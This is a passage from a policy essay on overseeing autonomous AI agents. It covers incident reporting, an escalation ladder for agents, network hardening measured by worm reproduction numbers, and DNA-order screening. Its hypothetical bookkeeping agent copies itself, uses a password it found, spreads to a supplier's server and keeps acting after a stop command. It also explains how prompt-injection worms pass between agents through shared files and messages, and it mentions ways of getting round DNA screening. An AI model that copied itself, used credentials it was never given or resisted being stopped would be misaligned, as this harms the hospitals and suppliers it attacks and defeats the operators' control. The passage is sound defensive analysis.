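The European Code goes furthest towards solving this problem. Developers who sign it agree to search police reports, news, social media and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and to help users and people who modify the models report incidents directly. But a developer that finds the hospital attack in the news may not be able to tell that its own model was involved.

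### Do cyber-incident laws fill the gap?

General cybersecurity law puts the duty to report on the organisation attacked, regardless of who built the agent or how much computation they used. The main American law of this kind is the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It could cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026).

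The duty does not apply yet, however. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October, which was still reviewing it on 11 November. Until the rule takes effect, the United States has several narrower duties. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, defence contractors have 72 hours to report an incident, and listed companies have four business days after deciding that an incident is material to investors.

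Even after the rule takes effect, three kinds of incident would go unreported. The first is an attack on a small organisation. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that most small businesses will be exempt, although they own many of the weakest systems. The second is an intrusion that does little damage to its immediate victim. The rule covers only "substantial" incidents, and a company might reasonably decide that a worm running on one of its graphics processors overnight was not substantial, even if it attacked a hundred other companies from there. The third is harm without an intrusion, such as the harm caused by Knight Capital's program, which used access it already had.

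The reports also contain little about agents. CISA's new form asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and uses a standard vocabulary for the attacker's methods so that analysts can connect attacks on different victims. A question about signs of an automated decision-maker, such as a change of tactics within seconds of a failure, would be easy to add and would give officials their first broad count of such attacks. In Europe, the Commission has at least begun to coordinate the two kinds of law. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft guidance of September 2025 explains how AI incident reports relate to those under NIS2 and other security laws.

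### Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits

Stock exchanges have clear triggers for halting trading. All US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, the main US share index, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent brings a second pause, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, and each time the market reopened without a collapse.

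These circuit breakers work because everyone accepts one public number as the measure, computers calculate it continuously, and almost every trade passes through a few institutions that can refuse it. They can still fail if the levels are badly chosen. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it fully at 7 per cent. Because the two levels were so close, traders who saw the pause had reason to sell before the market closed. It closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then abandoned the system.

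An agent platform resembles an exchange in the relevant ways, since every action of every agent passes through its software. The internet differs from an exchange because no single number measures how much harm agents are doing there, and nobody could pause all of them.

Since 2010, US rules have also required stockbrokers to check each order before it reaches the exchange and reject any that exceeds preset financial limits or looks like a mistake. Knight's checks did not compare its total exposure with a limit that would have stopped the orders. A similar check suits any service that agents must use to get something scarce. A cloud company can refuse an agent's request for a hundredth server, and a bank can refuse its tenth payment in a minute, without knowing anything about the agent's model. An agent running on stolen computers avoids the cloud company's check, but still faces the bank's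 if it needs money.

### Reports of near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those of other companies. The United States responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send it reports of near misses and mistakes. NASA runs the system instead of the regulator and removes names from the reports.

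A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must immediately notify investigators of accidents and certain dangerous events, such as a fire in flight.

The voluntary system depends on people who want to keep their licences and avoid crashes. People who build and run ordinary agents have similar motives, so a confidential channel could work well for them, but the stranger who attacked the hospital would have no interest in reporting. A developer whose agent found and used an administrator's password could warn others without publicly admitting fault. Regulators collect little of this information under current AI laws. The European Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. However, developers need only report near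 misses connected with an actual incident.

### Weak signals in drug safety

Drug regulators have to find harms that no single doctor can recognise. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, while doctors and patients can report any suspicion. Analysts then compare how often a particular harm appears in reports about one drug and in reports about all the others. The proportional reporting ratio is

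PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

where a is the number of reports that link the drug with the harm, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If 8 of 40 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, compared with 2,000 of 100,000 for the rest, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10. A common rule calls for a closer look when there are at least three cases, the ratio is 2 or more, and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation.

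Such a trigger can work with few reports. In July 1999, after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine, US health officials recommended suspending its use while they investigated. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

The ratio can also stay accurate despite heavy under-reporting. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. If only 6 per cent of every kind of reaction is reported for every drug, all four counts shrink in the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. The ratio is distorted when publicity makes people report one drug more than others.

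But analysts could not fill in the table for agents, because a hospital that has been attacked seldom knows the agent's model or harness, whereas a patient's doctor usually knows a drug's name and batch number. The decoys that identify a model from its writing might sometimes supply the name. Otherwise, analysts would have to group attacks by method, as CISA's standard vocabulary allows, and look for a method that suddenly becomes common. That could reveal a new harness in circulation even if nobody knew which model it used. The larger obstacle is that nobody can recall downloaded weights as a manufacturer can recall a vaccine.

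### An escalation ladder for a deployed agent

A platform can combine several triggers so that its response grows with the danger. The limits and times in the example below are illustrative and not an established standard. The example concerns a bookkeeping agent that may use one server, $50 of computing a day and a login that can read a company's accounts, but may not copy itself.

| Step | Behaviour and level | Who acts | Action | How it ends |
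|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | One blocked attempt to open a system outside its task | Platform's software | Keeps a full record and lets the agent continue | Seven days without another attempt |
| 2. Restrict | Any unauthorised copy on its own server, or more than $50 of computing in a day | Platform's software, within seconds | Stops the copy, blocks further spending and alerts the customer | Customer confirms the need and changes the permission |
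| 3. Suspend | Use of a credential it was not given, or getting money or computers from outside its account | Platform's software, then a reviewer | Stops the agent, cancels its logins and saves the evidence | Reviewer finds the cause and the platform fixes it |
| 4. Isolate and notify | Any new action more than ten seconds after a stop command, or a copy on someone else's machine | Platform and server host | Cut the network connection, warn affected owners at once and tell an authority within 24 hours | Platform and host show that no copy is still running, and the authority closes the case |

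Suppose the agent has a backlog of invoices one night and starts a copy of itself. The platform's software stops the copy and alerts the customer, who is asleep. A few minutes later, the agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and logs in with it. The software suspends the agent and cancels its logins. But the agent has already used the administrator's account to install a copy on a supplier's server, and that copy is still sending requests. The platform therefore moves to the fourth step, warns the supplier and notifies the authority.

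Most agents that reach the second step will have done nothing sinister, because copying can be a sensible response to a heavy load, as it was in Shanghai AI Lab's test. The ladder therefore compares each agent's behaviour with that agent's permissions, not with what agents usually do. An agent that manages online services might be allowed 20 copies, and would then reach the second step only with the twenty-first.

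An agent that continues after a stop command goes straight to the fourth step, because the first three depend on the platform's control over the agent. The ten seconds give a request already in progress time to finish. If a network fault kept the command from reaching the agent, nobody controls the agent in that case either, so the platform should still isolate it and explain the fault to the authority afterwards.

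### Can triggers act in time?

The ladder can trigger closer oversight before damage is done, because using a stolen password generally comes first. This partly answers the usual complaint that triggers work only after something has gone wrong. The complaint still applies to legal triggers that require death or injury, and for a harm as large as a pandemic, a rule that takes effect only after the first incident may be useless.

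Some harms also happen too fast for reports to stop them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrative access in under 13 hours, but OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until about nine days later. The Code gives a developer five days to report a cybersecurity breach, counted from when it becomes aware that its model was involved, so even that limit would have started only then. At the pace of Palisade's demonstration, an agent would jump between machines about 80 times in 72 hours. Software has to respond first, as it does in a stock market. A report a few days later can still help the next victim and show regulators which permissions or flaws to change.

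Many people will also prefer not to report. If a company expects a report to cost it $200,000 in lawyers and lost customers, and the fine for hiding an incident is $1 million, hiding it is cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. Raising the fine or lowering the cost of reporting would change that calculation. For near misses, protecting people who report honest mistakes, as aviation does, seems more promising than higher fines, because outsiders have almost no chance of discovering near misses.

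A false alarm in monitoring mainly wastes investigators' time, but a false alarm from a trigger may stop an agent in the middle of useful work. Suspending the bookkeeping agent for a night does little harm, but suspending one that schedules a hospital's operations could harm patients. An agent like that needs a safe way to stop, such as handing its current list to the staff. A platform can also spend a few weeks testing new triggers on past logs to see how many honest agents they would have stopped.

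### Who must act?

A duty should fall on someone who can learn of the behaviour and act on it, and whom a regulator can find. The operator, the person or company that gives the agent its goal, knows best what the agent was supposed to do, so operators should set permissions and report near misses. But criminal operators will ignore these duties, and hobbyists may not know about them.

Platforms meet all three conditions for the agents they run. They can act within seconds and have records to support a report, so they should carry out the automatic steps of a ladder. Giving the same duty to a volunteer who only publishes a harness would achieve nothing.

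Cloud companies and other hosts see less of what an agent is doing, but they can disconnect the machine it runs on, whatever model or harness it uses and whether or not the machine's owner agrees. They are best placed to act against an agent with no identifiable operator. Attackers could exploit a host that disconnects customers on unverified claims, so a host's duty to act should begin with a credible report from a victim or an authority, and the customer should have a quick way to appeal.

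If the agent runs on a home computer, as in the hospital attack, no platform is involved and the only host is the stranger's internet provider, which may see only encrypted traffic. Only the hospital is certain to notice the attack. Requiring victims to report attacks therefore covers the widest range of agents, including heuristic ones, but it adds work for people who have just been attacked and can stop the attack only on their own machines. A short first report within 72 hours, with legal protection for its contents and help in return, would be easier to justify than a long form backed by fines. Small organisations could use the same channel voluntarily.

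Model developers belong further down this list than current AI laws put them. They can act quickly when an agent uses their hosted service, as OpenAI did when it disabled the Hermes attacker's account, but once they have released a model's weights, they can only advise.

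## Can hardening the environment make an agent's skill matter less?

A hospital can harden its systems in advance so that many attacks fail, without knowing who built an attacking agent or how much computation went into it. If a login requires a physical security key, a stolen password alone is useless, whether the attacker is a person, a fixed script or a frontier model. A skilled agent may look for another way in, but hardening leaves fewer of them.

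### When does a spreading program die out?

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. For a program that spreads between computers, a simple version is

R = n × p

where n is the number of machines a copy can reach from the one it has taken over, and p is its chance of taking each of them before someone removes it. The spread tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

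Suppose each copy can reach 20 machines and has a 10 per cent chance of copying itself to each, so it makes two new copies on average (R = 2). One copy leads to two, then four, and about a thousand in the tenth generation. If the owner then divides the network so that each machine can reach only five others, R falls to 0.5, even though the agent is as skilled as before. An outbreak that starts on one machine now takes over an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 machines in total.

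The formula ignores that copies often attack the same machines, which slows growth as targets run out. It also ignores that an outbreak with R above 1 can die early by chance. More seriously for defenders, p can rise during an attack, because a password found on one machine may open others. Guan and colleagues built this into their worm's test network, where a password recovered from one machine was the way into some others.

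The formula also treats all machines as alike, which can hide dangerous exceptions. Suppose 95 of every 100 machines in the divided network can reach five others each, but the remaining five, which belong to administrators, can still reach 200 each. If the worm is equally likely to land on any machine, the average n is 14.75 and R is back up to about 1.5.

### What each measure changes

The table starts from R = 2 and applies one measure at a time, with illustrative numbers.

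| Measure | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Lowers p, because fewer machines have a usable flaw | Repairing 60% of vulnerable machines: R = 0.8 |
| Network division | Lowers n | Five reachable machines instead of 20: R = 0.5 |
| Checking every access request | Lowers p, because a machine gains no trust from being inside the network | Blocking half of the attacks that would have worked: R = 1 |
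| Least privilege (giving each account only the access it needs) | Lowers n and p, because a stolen account opens less | 12 machines at 6%: R = 0.72 |
| Quick isolation | Lowers p, because a copy has less time | Stopping a copy after 8 of its 20 attempts: R = 0.8 |

Because the effects multiply, several modest improvements can replace one drastic change. If the owner halves the number of reachable machines to 10, cuts the chance of success from 10 to 7 per cent and stops each copy 70 per cent of the way through its attempts, R is 10 × 0.07 × 0.7, or 0.49.

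Guan and colleagues recommend most of these measures. They also advise organisations to remove software they don't need and to use AI to find their own weaknesses first. Defenders should then compare how long they take to test and install a patch with how long a worm takes to spread. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of its network, and they expect later ones to be faster. Their advice rests on general security practice, since they did not run the worm against a hardened network. They plan to release the test environment, which would let others run that test.

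Patching would have protected less than half of that network. Eleven of the flaws came from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and three more were new. Most of the other machines had weaknesses that no supplier's patch would fix, such as default passwords, services that required no login, and errors in the fictional company's own web applications.

Dividing a network may work even better against an AI worm than against an older heuristic worm like WannaCry, which does not need a model. Most copies of an AI worm depend on a model running on another machine. If an office printer cannot contact the company's GPU servers, a copy on the printer cannot use a model there to plan its next attack.

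### Protecting agents from one another

Agents are also part of the environment that other agents act on. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies worms made of ordinary text. An attacker posts a message in a channel that an agent reads. The message persuades the agent to copy instructions into a file, such as its list of scheduled tasks. When the harness later loads that file, the model follows the instructions and posts them where other agents will read them. The victims' models do all the reasoning, so the attacker needs no model once the message is written.

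The attack worked in all three open-source harnesses that Zha and Wang tested. It spread through chains of three agents, including one that crossed between harnesses, without human action after the first message. In a separate comparison, both models complied every time, but they were older commercial models, and newer ones may resist better. With p that close to 1, dividing the network helps little, because R exceeds 1 as soon as each agent can reach two others, so defenders have to lower p.

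Ordinary permissions only partly contained a worm. When Zha and Wang blocked messaging, the worm's instructions stayed in the agent's files but could not spread. When they blocked writing to files, the instructions spread but did not persist. Blocking both messaging and file writing stopped the worm, but it also prevented the agent from doing its normal work.

The proposed defence tracks where text came from. The harness labels anything from outside as untrusted, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. It does not load an untrusted file into the model while the agent can still take risky actions, such as running commands or messaging other agents. The agent cannot edit the files that define its role, and its notes enter long-term memory only in a fixed format with no room for instructions. After reading an outside message, the agent cannot take risky actions until a check outside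 the model allows them again. Ordinary code enforces these rules, so the model does not have to recognise an attack.

In a test on one harness, the defence blocked every attack that Zha and Wang had demonstrated. They also prove that no such worm can persist, provided the harness controls every relevant read and every risky action and never loses a label. It is less clear how much the defence inconveniences users. Zha and Wang report that normal work continued, but have not published measurements of delay. An email assistant reads untrusted text all day, so a person might have to approve every reply under a strict version of the rule.

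### Proofs that cover every input

Testing can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. A ten-byte file has more than 10²⁴ possible contents, too many to try. A proof can cover all of them, but until recently experts needed years to write one for a substantial program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse) in a project with the verification company Theorem.

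The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The researchers restated what each test checks as a mathematical property of the compiled program. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. They rule out crashes and memory errors for every input under 64 megabytes. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work found hundreds of hidden bugs, including one that appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes.

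No agent, however skilled, can cause a memory error that a correct proof rules out. But each proof covers only part of a library, in single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use. The software that a verified program runs on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, reports that testing a verified compression program revealed a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran.

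Many serious flaws never cause a crash. For example, a banking program may run perfectly while letting customers approve their own loans. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that ruling out such errors requires first writing down exactly how the program should behave. Anthropic's experiments show how much such a description helps. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of 21 known logic bugs from source code alone, and 20 when researchers also gave it the rule that each bug broke, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the code alone, but it may have recalled some of them, since recent models could recall most of the older bugs. It found five of the nine that no model recalled.

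### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Most software has no such proof, so its safety still depends on finding and repairing flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with its strongest models, has made finding them much faster. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects could not keep up. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

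By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. About 30,000 more possible flaws were waiting for human review. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The two counts may differ partly because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until a waiting period ends.

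Counting reports also overstates how much danger they remove. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Sorting out such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs. Companies fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using a model already on general sale.

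A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, quoted by the security company Eclypsium, found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws in the US government's catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The worm in the experiment needed less than an eighth of that time to take half the network. CPO Magazine (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before this year's advances in AI, and that organisations had 50 per cent more of these flaws to repair. AI has increased the number of patches to install, though it may since have made installing them faster.

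Even perfectly prompt patching would not stop every attack. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* tracked 52 prominent flaws that attackers had used, and half were in use before they were publicly disclosed. Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws and chose cases that had already gone badly, so the share for all flaws is surely lower. Still, these cases are a reason to favour measures that work before a flaw is disclosed, such as network segmentation, least privilege and two-factor authentication.

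### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Hardening can also work outside computers, when a dangerous project depends on a small number of suppliers. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published genetic sequence would normally have to buy synthetic DNA. Many suppliers screen each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. An agent that can design the order still has to get it past these checks.

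Most of this screening is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who by their own estimate have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, follow a common procedure. The US framework, whose revision is long overdue, asked federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but did not bind companies selling to other customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory if the European Parliament and member states adopt it. Existing laws mainly control possession and export. In the United States, for example, a laboratory must register before holding DNA that can produce certain listed viruses.

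The checks have known gaps. The US framework first covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and was meant to lower the minimum to 50 in October 2026. A buyer can order shorter pieces and join them, or divide an order among suppliers that don't share order information. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Laboratories can also buy their own DNA-making machines, which may bypass suppliers' checks.

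Partial coverage protects much less in DNA screening than it does against a worm. Making 80 per cent of a network's machines immune cuts the worm's R by 80 per cent, but if 80 per cent of DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer can go to one of the others. A requirement that covers every supplier would therefore add much more protection than better software at the suppliers who already screen.

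### What hardening cannot fix

Some equipment cannot be patched because its maker no longer supplies updates. Hospital scanners and factory controllers may run for decades after updates stop, and replacing them can cost more than a small hospital has. Their owners can put them on a separate part of the network, but staff still need to move images and instructions in and out.

The organizations that would pay for hardening often aren't the ones that would gain most from it. Suppose a company can divide its network for $50,000. This would save it $30,000 in expected losses and save other companies $100,000, because attackers could no longer use its machines against theirs. The company would refuse, even though the change would produce a combined net gain of $80,000. Subsidies or legal duties can correct this, and so can manufacturers that sell products with safe settings on by default. The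 European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes the last approach, and its main duties for makers of connected products are due to apply from December 2027.

New flaws can also defeat several layers of protection at once. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model combined four previously unknown flaws to escape the Chrome browser's protections and start a program on the computer itself. Chrome is among the best-defended programs in the world. Anthropic told the software makers before publishing, and patches are available. A small model is unlikely to find such a chain itself, but it may be able to follow published instructions for one.

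Attackers can use the same tools as defenders. A company has the advantage of examining its own code before release, but attackers can study each patch it publishes to find where the old version was weak. Finding vulnerabilities faster therefore helps organisations that install patches quickly and may harm those that don't.

Finally, an agent can persuade a person instead of attacking a machine. At one bank in Project Glasswing, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer, which Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop. A bank can also harden its procedures, for instance by calling a number already on file before it pays a new recipient. That check works however convincing the caller is, but it protects only transactions handled by someone who must follow it. There may be no such check when a scammer persuades a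 lonely person to hand over cash, or when a network of fake accounts spreads a political lie.
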